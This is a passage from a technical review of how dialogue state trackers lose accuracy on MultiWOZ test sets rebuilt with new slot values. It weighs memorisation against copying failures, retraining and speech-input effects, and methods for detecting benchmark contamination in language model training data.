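| TRADE | CoCo+ rare | 49.4 | 18.6 | 30.8 | 62% |
| TripPy | CoCo+ rare | 61.3 | 35.5 | 25.8 | 42% |

Heck and colleagues introduced TripPy-R, the successor to TripPy, in 2022. TripPy has two original scores because the two teams clean up a tracker's output differently before scoring it.

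The papers' summaries of these results can mislead. Soltau and colleagues write that performance is "almost 50% worse" for most models, but the three smaller models lost 54 to 62 per cent of their JGA. The "29% drop" in the abstract by Qian and colleagues is a fall of 29 points, or 52 per cent of the original score, and it comes from a single tracker. They label that tracker's original score of 56.0% as a result on version 2.1, but elsewhere in the paper it scores 57.9% on version 2.1 and 56.0% on version 2.2. If 57.9% is the right baseline, the fall is 30.9 points.

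*Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) reports a much smaller loss for SimpleTOD, "more than 8%", on version 2.2 with new names from the same source. The paper credits this result to Qian and colleagues, who built the test set, but they published no such score for SimpleTOD, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Li and colleagues also tested value substitution alone. When the new values came from the MultiWOZ test set, JGA fell by up to 11.8 points. When they came from outside MultiWOZ, it fell by about 10 points more for each of three trackers.

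TRADE's 18.6% on CoCo+ is close to the lowest score it could have got. CoCo+ leaves a turn unchanged if the user adds no new information, and TRADE's correct answers on those turns make up 13.8% of the test set. On the remaining turns, its correct answers fell from 35.6% of the test set to 4.8%, a drop of 87%.

A large fall in JGA doesn't mean that a tracker gets most of the new values wrong. Suppose that each state contains four replaced values and that a tracker fails on each with probability q, independently of the others. Then

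new JGA = original JGA × (1 − q)⁴.

Solving for q gives these failure rates:

| Tracker and set | Failure rate per new value |
|---|---|
| seq2seq, DSTC11 | 22% |
| BART tracker, Qian set | 17% |
| TripPy, Heck set | 8% |
| D3ST-XXL, DSTC11 | 7% |

On these assumptions, the seq2seq model still handles 78% of the new values, although it loses 62 per cent of its JGA.

### What else changes with the values

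Memorisation can make a tracker fail on new values in two ways. The tracker may output a value it remembers from training, or it may rely on familiar values to detect that the user has given one, and so leave the slot empty when the value is new. In both cases, the overlap between training and test values raises the tracker's score on the original test set, but only the first kind of failure puts a training value in the output.

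Several other causes could lower the score too, and the rebuilt sets differ in which of them apply:

| Possible cause | DSTC11 | Qian set | Heck set | CoCo+ rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the wrong type | no | disputed | no | no |
| Rare spellings | likely | unlikely | possible | unlikely |
| New formats for times or dates | possible | no | possible | yes |
| New combinations of slots | no | no | no | yes |

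Names of the wrong type can confuse a tracker even in ordinary data. In a small set of cinema bookings, Heck and colleagues found that some versions of TripPy-R regularly mistook the film title "last christmas" for the date of the showing. A restaurant's name in place of a train station could cause a similar mistake. But DSTC11 replaces cities with cities and hotels with hotels, and it produced some of the largest falls in the table, so names of the wrong type can't explain the falls in general.

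Rare spellings are a more serious possibility for DSTC11. Most of the thousands of American cities on its list must be small towns. Soltau and colleagues' examples of speech recognition errors include "moxee", "kinbrae" and "hennessey", all names of such towns. A language model's tokenizer splits such a name into several short pieces, and the model has to reproduce every piece in order.

Times may have changed format as well. For the spoken version of the challenge, Soltau and colleagues converted 24-hour times to the 12-hour clock so that people would read them naturally. They don't say whether the written scores come from the converted text. If those scores do, part of the fall comes from the new time format.

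Scoring may also be stricter on new names. TripPy's scoring accepts spelling variants of a label that were collected from the training set, and an invented name has no such variants. The effect is probably small, because when Qian and colleagues accepted near matches on version 2.2, their BART tracker gained only 1.5 points.

### Wording and combinations of details

Mild changes to the wording of a dialogue don't necessarily lower a tracker's score much. When Li and colleagues translated user messages into German and back, which changed the wording but kept the slot values, no tracker lost more than 2 points.

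They cope less well with heavier rewording. Cho and colleagues used paraphrases that replaced 74% of the words but kept the values. They then counted the turns that a tracker got right both before and after the change, and did the same for dialogues with scrambled names:

| Tracker | Original JGA | Right before and after rewording | Right before and after scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | 62.3 | 36.2 | 16.5 |
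| BART tracker | 52.5 | 43.0 | 9.8 |

After rewording alone, TripPy got wrong 42 per cent of the turns it had previously got right, and the BART tracker got wrong 18 per cent. With scrambled names, the figures were 74 per cent for TripPy and 81 per cent for the BART tracker. The DSTC11, Qian and Heck sets keep the original phrasing, so rewording can't explain their results. It may explain part of the fall on CoCo+, where a language model writes new messages.

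Li and colleagues switched off the steps of CoCo one at a time to see how much each contributed. (CoCo+ is the same method with value substitution as a fallback.) These are the resulting JGA scores:

| Version of CoCo | TRADE | SimpleTOD | TripPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| all steps | 26.2 | 31.6 | 42.3 |
| existing values left unchanged | 34.1 | 40.9 | 48.3 |
| no slots added | 30.4 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| no classifier to filter messages | 25.3 | 30.5 | 41.3 |

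Keeping the existing values raised TRADE's score by 7.9 points, while not adding slots raised it by 4.2. SimpleTOD shows the same pattern. For TripPy, not adding slots made the bigger difference, raising the score by 8.1 points, compared with 6.0 for keeping the existing values. The two effects overlap, because CoCo also fills the added slots from its list of new values. Still, the fall in scores on CoCo is clearly due to more than memorised values.

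The last row helps rule out mislabelled messages as a main cause, since the scores fell by only about one point without the classifier.

### A tracker that can only copy

TripPy copies names from the dialogue, so it can't output a name that the researchers have removed. Its JGA still falls to 40.1% on the Heck set and 29.2% on the Qian set, so a fall of this size can happen without any recall of old names. On the Qian set, TripPy does about as well as the BART tracker, which can produce names memorised in training and scores 27.0%. Both results vary by about 2 points between training runs, so the difference may be chance.

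Heck and colleagues traced most of TripPy-R's loss on the Qian set to its slot gate, which did 23.3% worse on train slots and 6.4% worse on other slots. Losses of this size can explain a large fall in JGA. If a state has two train stations and one hotel name, and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that the gate still handles all three is 0.767 × 0.767 × 0.936 = 55%, which would reduce a JGA of 56% to about 31%. With two names and no stations, JGA would be about 49%. Trains come up in about half of the test dialogues, so by this rough estimate the gate accounts for most, but not all, of the fall.

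The gate could fail because the names are unfamiliar or because they are the wrong type. Heck and colleagues favour the second explanation for the train slots. They also tried masking, which hides the values in the system's messages:

| TripPy-R | Heck set | Qian set |
|---|---|---|
| without masking | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| with masking | 43.0 | 36.0 |

Both sets contain unfamiliar names, but masking made a clear difference only on the Qian set, where it recovered 6.3 of the 26.3 lost points. This supports the view that names in the Qian set lead the tracker to assign them to the wrong slot. If unfamiliar names in the system's messages were the main problem, masking should have helped on the Heck set too. Masking can't help with names that only the user mentions, because TripPy-R needs those names in its input to copy them.

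But names of the wrong type can't fully explain the poor results on trains. TripPy also did worst on trains in the Heck set, where the invented names fit their slots. On CoCo+, it lost accuracy on most train slots, although the new destinations were real Californian places such as Fullerton. CoCo+ also replaced weekdays with dates, which may have added to the loss. A likely reason for the poor results is that the training data contain so few stations that a tracker can do well without learning how people mention unfamiliar ones.

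If so, the gate's failures are partly a form of memorisation, even though TripPy never outputs an old name. This would fit Cho and colleagues' finding that TripPy stopped detecting some scrambled names as training went on.

### Old names among the errors

The errors made by trackers that generate their output show whether recall is involved. Soltau et al. and Qian et al. both give examples of a model returning a name that was not in the dialogue, but neither team counted how often this happened.

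Cho and colleagues sampled errors on scrambled names, which give a rough idea of how much of the fall is memorisation. About 60% of the generators' errors were empty slots and about 40% were wrong values. Some of the wrong values were garbled copies, so fewer than 40% of the errors can have been old names.

If the same proportions held for the BART tracker on the Qian set, wrong values would account for at most about 12 of the 29 lost points. This is only a rough guide, because the sample covers errors that appeared during later training, and real names may produce different errors from scrambled ones. "Best western of long beach" is easier to copy than "mbadgceir", but it might also lead the model to output a similar hotel name from its training data.

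Researchers could measure memorisation directly by sorting the wrong values in saved predictions into four groups: the removed name, another name from the training set, a near copy of the correct name, and anything else. A high share of removed names would be strong evidence of memorisation, because those names no longer appear anywhere in the input.

### Why the largest model lost less

D3ST-XXL lost 14.7 points on DSTC11, about half as many as D3ST-large. The difference is too large to ignore, although Soltau and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

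The design of D3ST explains little of it. *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling* (2022) introduced the tracker, which adds a short description of each slot to the input, along with possible values. On DSTC11, D3ST-base scored 22.0% and the plain seq2seq model scored 20.8%. Both use the base version of the language model T5, so the descriptions made hardly any difference at this size, though a larger model may use them better.

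The obvious difference between the D3ST models is size, but JGA on DSTC11 doesn't rise gradually with it. JGA rises by only 3.2 points from base to large, then by 17.9 from large to XXL. Soltau and colleagues give 3 billion parameters for D3ST-large and 11 billion for D3ST-XXL, but T5-large normally has about 770 million, so the increase in size from large to XXL may be closer to 14-fold than fourfold.

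A larger model might do better because it retained more of the new names from pretraining. T5 was pretrained on web text, which mentions many American cities and hotel chains and so can include names that are missing from MultiWOZ. A model with more parameters can retain more of these names. If this explanation is right, D3ST-XXL would lose its advantage on invented names.

Alternatively, the larger model may be better at copying whatever the user types. The results with spoken input fit this explanation. Soltau and colleagues ran the same dialogues through a speech recogniser, which often misspelled the names:

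| Input | D3ST-large | D3ST-XXL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| written text | 25.2 | 43.1 | 17.9 |
| synthetic speech | 20.5 | 27.3 | 6.8 |
| people reading the text aloud | 18.6 | 23.6 | 5.0 |
| people using their own words | 18.0 | 21.8 | 3.8 |

D3ST-XXL lost most of its advantage when the input no longer contained the correct spelling. A model that copies accurately also copies the speech recogniser's errors, such as "kinbray". A model that had learned the names well might have corrected some of them, although recovering Moxee from "marcy" would be hard.

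Studies of reading comprehension, in which a model answers questions about a passage, also suggest that size helps. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, replaced names in a question-answering test with African ones and found that large models coped better than base-sized ones. Many African names are probably rare in the models' pretraining text. The larger models may be better at copying unfamiliar names from the passage, or they may know more rare names, and the result fits either explanation.

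More pretraining alone doesn't bring the same benefit. Cho and colleagues tested a version of TripPy whose language model had trained on another 70 million conversations. It got 16.2% of turns right both before and after scrambling, compared with 16.5% for ordinary TripPy. A BART tracker with extra training on more than 50 language tasks scored 7.8%, compared with 9.8% without it. Scrambled names can't be learned in advance, so this test measures copying rather than knowledge. Running D3ST-XXL on it would show whether copying or knowledge explains that model's smaller fall.

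Under either explanation, the smaller fall is a real advantage for a service that handles American cities. But if the model relies on the names having appeared in its pretraining data, the DSTC11 score will overstate how well it handles places that are rarely mentioned on the web.

### A missing control

All the comparisons so far replace original values with new ones, which changes two things at once. The new value no longer matches those in similar training dialogues, and it is also unfamiliar to the tracker. A control test would replace each value with another from the training set, for example Cambridge with Ely. Nearly all MultiWOZ test values occur in training, so researchers could easily do this by exchanging hotel names, restaurant names and stations between test dialogues.

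With this extra test set, the fall divides into two parts:

cost of the exchange = JGA with original values − JGA with other familiar values

cost of unfamiliar values = JGA with other familiar values − JGA with unseen values

The cost of the exchange includes recall, because a tracker that has learned to answer "cambridge" in a certain context will be wrong when the user says Ely. It also includes any damage from the editing, such as labels that no longer fit. The cost of unfamiliar values includes dependence on familiar names. A further set with rare spellings, and a count of the types of error, would help to separate the causes:

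| Cause | Other familiar values | Ordinary unseen values | Unseen values with rare spellings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recall from context | falls | falls | falls | old name |
| dependence on familiar names | little change | falls | falls | empty slot |
| difficulty with rare spellings | little change | little change | falls | garbled name |
| damage from editing | falls | falls | falls | correct answer marked wrong |

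Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, ran a similar comparison for reading comprehension. They replaced the name that answers the question, everywhere in the passage, with a name from another test answer, a name from a public database or a random string. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for the language model BERT on three datasets:

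| Names | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 73.4 | 60.0 | 81.2 |
| from other answers in the test set | 59.0 | 56.8 | 78.7 |
| from databases | 50.4 | 54.9 | 78.8 |
| random strings | 25.4 | 49.5 | 76.9 |

On TriviaQA, scores fell 23.0 points with database names and 14.4 points with names from the same test set. Without the second figure, the whole 23.0-point drop would have looked like an effect of new names. On SQuAD, database names were no harder than names from the test set. This comparison doesn't exactly match the proposed control, because a name from the test set may still be missing from the training data.

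Yan and colleagues think the datasets differ because of how their creators collected them. For SQuAD and HotpotQA, people marked the answer in the passage. For TriviaQA, a program searched for web text containing the answer, but the text may not support that answer. This may make a model more likely to learn facts about particular names, for example that Jack Higgins is an author.

In MultiWOZ, the value usually appears in the conversation, just as a SQuAD answer appears in the passage. Yet trackers' scores fall far more on MultiWOZ than BERT's do on SQuAD. The scores aren't directly comparable, because joint goal accuracy (JGA) requires every slot to be right, while a SQuAD question has one answer. Repetition may also contribute, because MultiWOZ uses the same few dozen hotels and stations in thousands of dialogues, and memorising them helps a tracker score higher.

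The study also found that replacing place names lowered scores the most. On TriviaQA, replacement names from a database lowered scores by 36.3 points for places, 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organisations. Train slots also contain place names, which is another reason to doubt that names of the wrong type explain all of TripPy's difficulty with trains.

The closest test to this control on MultiWOZ substitutes values from the first list by Li and colleagues, which mixes familiar values with misspellings and unseen times. This list lowered scores by up to 11.8 points, and truly outside values lowered them by about 10 more. So roughly half of the loss from value substitution may come from something other than outside values. Because the list includes misspellings and unseen times, we can't tell how much of that half would remain with correctly spelled, familiar values.

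### How much is memorisation

The DSTC11 results put a limit on how much of the fall can come from the test set itself. All four models processed the same altered dialogues. If broken labels, contradictions or changed formats had made many of the turns impossible to get right, D3ST-XXL would have lost those points too. It lost 14.7, so such faults probably cost the other models no more than that:

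| Tracker | Total fall | Fall beyond that of D3ST-XXL | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | 34.6 | 19.9 | 58% |
| D3ST-base | 32.2 | 17.5 | 54% |
| D3ST-large | 29.3 | 14.6 | 50% |

At least half of the fall for the smaller models therefore comes from how they handle new values. This estimate assumes that faults in the test set affect all the models about equally. If larger models handle unusual time formats better, for example, faults could explain somewhat more of the smaller models' fall.

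This half includes recall, dependence on familiar names and difficulty with rare spellings. The last partly overlaps with memorisation, because training on a small set of repeated names may leave a tracker poor at copying, even if it doesn't output one of those names.

Memorisation probably accounts for a smaller share of the fall on the Qian set. TripPy lost 26.1 points there but only 15.2 on the Heck set, even though Heck and colleagues replaced values in more slots. The 10.9-point difference, about two fifths of the fall on the Qian set, probably has more to do with which names the researchers chose than with their being new. But the Heck set may be unusually easy, because Heck and colleagues picked the names by hand and used the same replacement throughout.

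If memorisation means any advantage from having seen the test values in training, it probably accounts for about half or more of the fall for the smaller generators on DSTC11. Recall of specific old names probably accounts for less. Such recall explains none of TripPy's fall and, if the errors that Cho and colleagues sampled are typical, less than two fifths of the fall for generators.

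## Retraining on varied values, and a false conclusion the overlap had produced

Retraining a tracker on more varied values is another way to find out why scores fall on the rebuilt sets. If its scores recover, most of the altered dialogues must be solvable, and the original training data had left the tracker unable to handle new values. If its scores stay low, either the dialogues are faulty or more variety isn't enough to teach the task.

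The usual method is to replace slot values, this time in the training dialogues, so that memorising them no longer helps. A model that ignores the conversation and guesses the train's destination from the original frequencies has an average loss of about 0.753 × ln 13 = 1.9, where 0.753 is the slot's normalised Shannon entropy. If the cities are drawn uniformly from a list of 10,000, guessing has a loss of ln 10,000 = 9.2. Copying the name from the dialogue can bring the loss close to zero in both cases. The model also can't use the rest of the conversation to recall a memorised city, because each altered copy has a different one.

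### Keeping the training and test lists apart

The new training values must not appear in the test list. Otherwise a tracker could memorise them as it did the old ones, and its recovery would prove nothing. Li and colleagues made sure their two lists had no values in common. Soltau and colleagues write only that they used a different list for training. Jacqmin and colleagues took towns, hotels and restaurants from OpenStreetMap, a public map of the world, so some American towns may be in both their training data and the organisers' test set.

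In *Joint Speech and Text Training*, Vendrame, Yusuf and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on SpokenWOZ, a collection of recorded booking conversations, and on the text of MultiWOZ's training set. The model reached a joint goal accuracy (JGA) of 19.0% on the rebuilt DSTC11 validation set. Adding the text of the rebuilt test set to the training data raised this to 23.1%. The test and validation dialogues are different conversations, but their names come from the same American lists. Vendrame and colleagues attribute the gain to these shared values, although some of it may come from having more dialogues.

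### How far trackers recover

Soltau and colleagues generated about 100 times the original amount of training data, with new cities, restaurants and times. Li and colleagues added dialogues from CoCo+, which changes the values and also combines details in unusual ways. These are the results on written text:

| Tracker | Rebuilt set | JGA before retraining | JGA after retraining | Share of the fall recovered |
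|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | DSTC11 | 20.1 | 41.7 | 61% |
| D3ST-base | DSTC11 | 22.0 | 41.6 | 61% |
| D3ST-large | DSTC11 | 25.2 | 44.2 | 65% |
| D3ST-XXL | DSTC11 | 43.1 | 52.8 | 66% |
| TripPy | CoCo+ rare | 35.5 | 56.2 | 80% |

The recovery suggests that the original training data caused most of the fall. D3ST-XXL finished only 5.0 points below its score on the original set, so broken labels and contradictions in the DSTC11 set probably lowered its score by no more than about that much. A tracker by Jacqmin and colleagues, built on T5-large and trained with replaced values, scored 55.0% on the written version of the DSTC11 set, about the same as D3ST-large on the original dialogues.

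We can't tell from the retraining results which error was fixed, because a tracker would improve whether it had been outputting old names or missing new ones. Soltau and colleagues also edited the training and test dialogues in the same way, so a tracker could learn side effects of the editing, such as trains that leave at odd minutes. They don't report results for a model trained equally long on the original dialogues, which would show how much of the gain comes from longer training.

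The CoCo+ result is less specific to values, because the same generator wrote the new user messages for both training and testing, and the training messages included the rare combinations that made the test hard.

TripPy's score on the original test set rose only from 61.3% to 62.6%, while its score on the rebuilt set rose by 20.7 points. A developer with only the original test set would see little reason to retrain.

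Varied values also help when users speak. In tests of OLISIA, their winning DSTC11 system, Jacqmin and colleagues added one type of altered training data at a time. The table gives the JGA on the rebuilt test set:

| Training data | Synthetic speech | People reading aloud | People using their own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 32.2 | 28.3 | 26.8 |
| with new values | 40.2 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| with simulated recognition errors as well | 40.3 | 36.0 | 34.3 |
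| with paraphrases as well | 37.3 | 33.9 | 31.5 |

New slot values brought by far the largest gain. Paraphrases from a language model lowered the scores, perhaps because some no longer fitted the conversation or its labels. *Adapting Text-based Dialogue State Tracker for Spoken Dialogues* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gain from the organisers' augmented data. The score of its third-placed system rose from 34.1% to 40.3% on synthetic speech in the validation set.

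Even after this training, a tracker's answer can depend on which names it has seen. Jacqmin and colleagues had five trackers vote on each value. Five trackers trained on the same data scored 44.4% on synthetic speech in the validation set, barely above a single tracker's 44.1%. Five trained on different versions of the data, most with different replacement names, scored 47.8%. The researchers suggest that the models hadn't fully learned to treat one name like another.

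### Dropout and token noising

Training on a hundred times as much data takes much more computation. Two methods avoid this by changing the value words during training instead of adding dialogues. They suit trackers like TripPy, which copy a value by marking its position in the text. The position stays correct whatever word is there, so the labels don't have to change.

Slot-value dropout replaces some of the value words with a placeholder for unknown words. In "i want to go to cambridge", the placeholder may replace "cambridge", and the tracker then has to mark that position using only the surrounding words. But the placeholder occurs only in training, not in real use. Heck and colleagues therefore developed token noising, which inserts a random word from the most common fifth of the model's vocabulary.

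Token noising raised TripPy-R's average from 88.6% to 95.6% on sim-M, the cinema dataset in which every film title in the test set is new. The model also stopped treating the film title "last christmas" as a date. On the ordinary MultiWOZ test set the difference was only about a point, which isn't surprising for a test with so few new values.

The gains on rebuilt versions of MultiWOZ were also small. TripPy-R scored about 2 points higher than TripPy on the set with invented names, and about the same on the set by Qian and colleagues. Even the 2-point gain may come from other changes in TripPy-R.

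One possible reason is that the noise was light. Heck and colleagues replaced each value word with a probability of 10% for MultiWOZ. A two-word name therefore stays intact 0.9² = 81% of the time and loses both words only 1% of the time, so a tracker can still fit most of the training data by memorising names. Value replacement, by contrast, can change every name in every copy.

TripPy-R also uses history dropout, which randomly removes earlier turns during training. This makes it harder for the tracker to recall a value from a familiar conversation.

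### How the overlap hid the cost of speech

When Soltau and colleagues were preparing a challenge on spoken dialogue, the overlap at first misleadingly made speech recognition errors look like a modest problem with an easy solution. On the original validation set, their seq2seq tracker scored 58.1% on written text but 47.2% on transcripts from a speech recogniser. Retraining it on such transcripts raised the latter score to 56.0%, recovering 8.8 of the 10.9 lost points.

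The rebuilt set gave a different answer. All the trackers in the last four rows of this table had trained on the augmented data, so they could already handle many new names in writing:

| Test set and tracker | Speech | Written text | Transcripts | Transcripts, after retraining on transcripts | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, seq2seq | not stated | 58.1 | 47.2 | 56.0 | 81% |
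| Rebuilt, seq2seq | people using their own words | 41.7 | 24.1 | 25.6 | 9% |
| Rebuilt, D3ST-base | synthetic | 41.6 | 27.7 | 27.1 | none |
| Rebuilt, D3ST-large | synthetic | 44.2 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 3% |
| Rebuilt, D3ST-XXL | synthetic | 52.8 | 32.1 | 38.4 | 30% |

Speech input lowered these trackers' scores by 14 to 21 points, and retraining on transcripts recovered little of the loss for all but the largest. Soltau and colleagues call the first set of results "incorrect and misleading".

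Memorised values explain the difference. Suppose the recogniser writes "cam bridge" for Cambridge. The training transcripts contain the same mistake with the correct label, so the tracker learns to turn "cam bridge" into "cambridge". This works on the original test set, where the same few stations and hotels come up again, but not for Kinbrae, an American town that the recogniser wrote as "kinbray", if Kinbrae isn't in the training data.

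The errors of a later tracker fit this explanation. Druart, Jacqmin and colleagues (2023), in *Are Cascade Dialogue State Tracking Models Speaking Out of Turn*, compared predictions from written text with predictions from transcripts of human speech. On the transcripts, the precision of predicted values fell by about 18% for open slots, 10% for times and only 1% for closed slots. The tracker corrected "huntington" to "huntingdon", an English town that also appears in the original MultiWOZ. But it changed "boney to boyd" to "boisey to boise", apparently because Boise is a better-known city.

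Rebuilding the test set alone would not have exposed the mistake; the training data also had to be varied. With only the original training values, the seq2seq tracker scored 20.1% on written text and 16.5% on paraphrased speech, and retraining on transcripts recovered half of the 3.6-point loss. The loss from speech seemed small because the tracker was already failing on most of the written dialogues, so there were few correct answers that recognition errors could make wrong.

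Part of the extra loss in this comparison may come from the choice of names, since the names of small American towns are probably harder to recognise than "cambridge". Soltau and colleagues give the recogniser's error rate only for the rebuilt sets, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Retraining on transcripts isn't useless either. On paraphrased speech, it raised D3ST-XXL from 26.1% to 30.9%. (The paper's text gives 28.2% and 33.5%, which don't match its table, but the gain is about 5 points either way.)

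The mistaken conclusion that retraining on transcripts solved the problem could have given researchers little reason to improve how systems recognise and spell names. On the rebuilt set, a better recogniser raised D3ST-XXL's score on paraphrased speech from 30.9% to 34.3%. Yoon and colleagues gained more by correcting the spelling of names in the tracker's output against a database made from Wikipedia, which raised their score on synthetic speech from 26.2% to 34.1%.

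### Later systems on the spoken test sets

OLISIA won the challenge with 37.9% on paraphrased speech and 39.5% on speech read aloud. The best later result here is only slightly higher. In *Retrieval Augmented End-to-End Spoken Dialog Models*, Wang, Shafran and colleagues (2024) gave their model a list of 14,000 names from the test set. For each user turn, a search component selected up to ten names that resembled the audio and added them to the model's input. This raised JGA from 32.7% to 38.6%.

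Supplying the names is reasonable, because a real booking service has a list of its hotels and stations, but it makes the score hard to compare with the scores of systems without one. Wang and colleagues also trained the search component on 2,500 names from the challenge's training data. The original MultiWOZ has far fewer names, so they probably used the organisers' augmented dialogues.

Several later systems trained on the original Cambridge values. In *Is One Brick Enough to Break the Wall*, Druart, Vielzeuf and Estève (2023) tested four systems that build each new state from their own previous one, and these scored between 14.6% and 21.3% on human speech. In *Approaching Dialogue State Tracking via Aligning Speech Encoders and LLMs*, Sedláček, Yusuf and colleagues (2025) connected a speech model to the language model Gemma-2-9B. Their system scored 42.2% on SpokenWOZ but 24.8% on the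 rebuilt MultiWOZ test set. They point to unseen names as the remaining problem, but don't report replacing any values.

Vendrame and colleagues got 32.4% with a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, and left value replacement to future work. They also prompted Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose model, to do the task without training on the dialogues. It scored 20.8%, though this result depends on the prompt and is weak evidence about newer models.

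| System | Year | Speech | JGA | New values in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLISIA | 2023 | read aloud | 39.5 | yes |
| OLISIA | 2023 | own words | 37.9 | yes |
| model with a list of names | 2024 | probably own words | 38.6 | probably |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2025 | read aloud | 24.8 | none reported |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2025 | not stated | 32.4 | no |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | not stated | 20.8 | no task training |

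The 2025 systems score below the challenge winner even though they use much larger language models. They were trained without value replacement, which may explain much of the gap. Without it, a single OLISIA tracker scored 28.3% on speech read aloud, only 3.5 points above Gemma-2-9B. But the systems also use different recognisers and handle the conversation history differently, so a firm answer would require retraining one of the newer models on varied values.

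Some recent work reports results only on SpokenWOZ. *AVERT* (Lee and Pfister, 2026) checks each predicted value against the audio and reaches 40.1% on that benchmark, compared with 45.5% for the best system it lists. It mentions the DSTC11 challenge only as earlier work.

These higher scores don't show that trackers now handle new names better. Vendrame and colleagues also ran their shared-names experiment in the other direction, adding the text of SpokenWOZ's test set to the training data. The score on SpokenWOZ's validation set rose from 30.6% to 32.6%, a relative gain of 7%, compared with 22% on the rebuilt MultiWOZ. The gain may have been smaller because SpokenWOZ's training set already contains most of the names in its validation set. Measuring the coverage of its open slots would show whether it has the same overlap that the DSTC11 organisers set out to remove from MultiWOZ.

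## Finding test material in the training data of language models

Anyone can search MultiWOZ's training set for test values, but a large language model is trained on a large part of the web, and its developer often doesn't disclose which part. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed training data.

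Test material can also get into training data without anyone copying the benchmark. LibriSpeech, a standard test for speech recognition, consists of recordings of people reading free e-books from Project Gutenberg. The Pile, a public collection of training text, includes many of the same books. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) found that the Pile contains the text of 6,873 of the 11,126 recordings (62%) in LibriSpeech's development and test sets. This text makes up about one millionth of the Pile's tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes.

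The available methods depend on how much access the developer gives:

| Access | Method | Sign of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| training text | n-gram or embedding search | the text contains the item or a close match |
| probabilities of words | likelihood and order tests | the item, or the benchmark's published order, is unusually probable |
| output text only | completion tests | the model supplies a missing part of the item |

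### Searching the training text

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. To search for a test item, researchers usually convert it to lower case, strip the punctuation, and look up each of its n-grams in an index of the training text. They flag the item if the share of matching n-grams exceeds a threshold, or sometimes if even one n-gram matches.

Overlap checks of this kind go back at least to GPT-3. In 2020, its developers flagged over 90% of the items in some benchmarks, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). For Llama 2, over 16% of MMLU was flagged. But an item can be flagged even if its answer didn't leak. The passage in a reading test often comes from the web, so it can match even if the question and answer never appeared there.

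Rewording can hide a test item from the search. Tseng and colleagues had this problem with Common Voice, another speech benchmark, because they could search efficiently only for exact sentences. In their example, a phrase begins "For over one hundred" in one version and "For more than one hundred" in the other. If the full test sentence were "For over one hundred years the town has held a market every Saturday", it would have 13 words and therefore six 8-grams.

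| Sentence in the training text | Matching 8-grams |
|---|---|
| For more than one hundred years the town has held a market every Saturday | 4 of 6 |
| For over one hundred years the village has held a market every Saturday | 0 of 6 |
| The town's Saturday market is over a century old | 0 of 6 |

An exact search would miss all three. An 8-gram search with a threshold of 30% would find the first but not the second, even though only one word has changed. That word is in the middle of the sentence, so every 8-gram includes it. Shorter n-grams would find the second sentence too, but they would also match unrelated text that happens to contain "one hundred years".

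An n-gram search is also poor at detecting value overlap. "Acorn guest house" has only three words, so any 8-gram that includes it also includes part of the surrounding sentence, which varies between dialogues.

Comparing whole documents makes small differences matter less. To find LibriSpeech's books in the Pile, Tseng and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pieces of text that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. After checking candidates by hand, they counted pairs above 0.7 as copies, even if one edition had "in coloured silks" where the other had "in silks".

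Embedding search finds training texts that are similar in meaning to test items. A model converts each test item and training text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers retrieve the training texts with the closest embeddings to each test item, and a person or another model then judges whether any of them reveals the answer.

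This could find the sentence about the century-old market, or a program that solves a test problem with different variable names. The judging step matters because two texts may have similar embeddings only because they are about the same topic. The method takes a lot of computation, since a model has to process the whole training text. Fu and colleagues list similarity judged by a language model among the few approaches that may still work when the training data contain only a reworded item.

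### Tests on the model's probabilities

When the training text is secret, researchers can check whether the model finds a test item unusually easy to predict. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. A low perplexity means that the model predicted the text well. A variant called Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, for example the lowest 20%. It assumes that an unseen text contains more words that the model finds surprising.

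Both measures also give good scores to predictable text. Tseng and colleagues found that Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, gave slightly higher probabilities to the LibriSpeech sentences in the Pile than to the others. But a simple language model trained on neither group did the same. The sentences in the Pile were already easier to predict, so the Pythia result wasn't clear evidence of memorisation.

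Researchers have tried to correct for this by comparing the item with a similar one that the model can't have seen, such as a copy with some words replaced by synonyms. But if the synonyms are rarer, the copy is less probable even when the model has seen neither version. Another correction compares the model with a second model that hasn't seen the item, but that is hard to verify when developers don't disclose their training data.

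The published order of a benchmark offers a way around the problem. In the test that Fu and colleagues describe, the auditor measures how probable the model finds the benchmark's items in their published order, then does the same for many random orders. A model that has never seen the benchmark should have no preference for the published order. If b of m random orders are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

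p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If the model gives the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random orders, p = 0.01. Predictable items don't distort this test, because every order contains the same items. The test assumes that the items have no natural order. If the benchmark goes from easy to hard, or groups its questions by topic, a model might give that order a higher probability without having seen it. The test can miss contamination if the training data contained the items in a different order or scattered over many pages.

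Single items give a weak signal, so other methods combine the evidence from a whole dataset. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, evaluated three:

- **LLM Dataset Inference** calculates several probability scores for the suspect items and for a set of unseen items, then tests whether the suspect items score systematically higher. The unseen items have to come from the same distribution.
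- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** is for cases where no such unseen items exist. It trains a generator to write artificial ones, which have to be realistic enough for a fair comparison.
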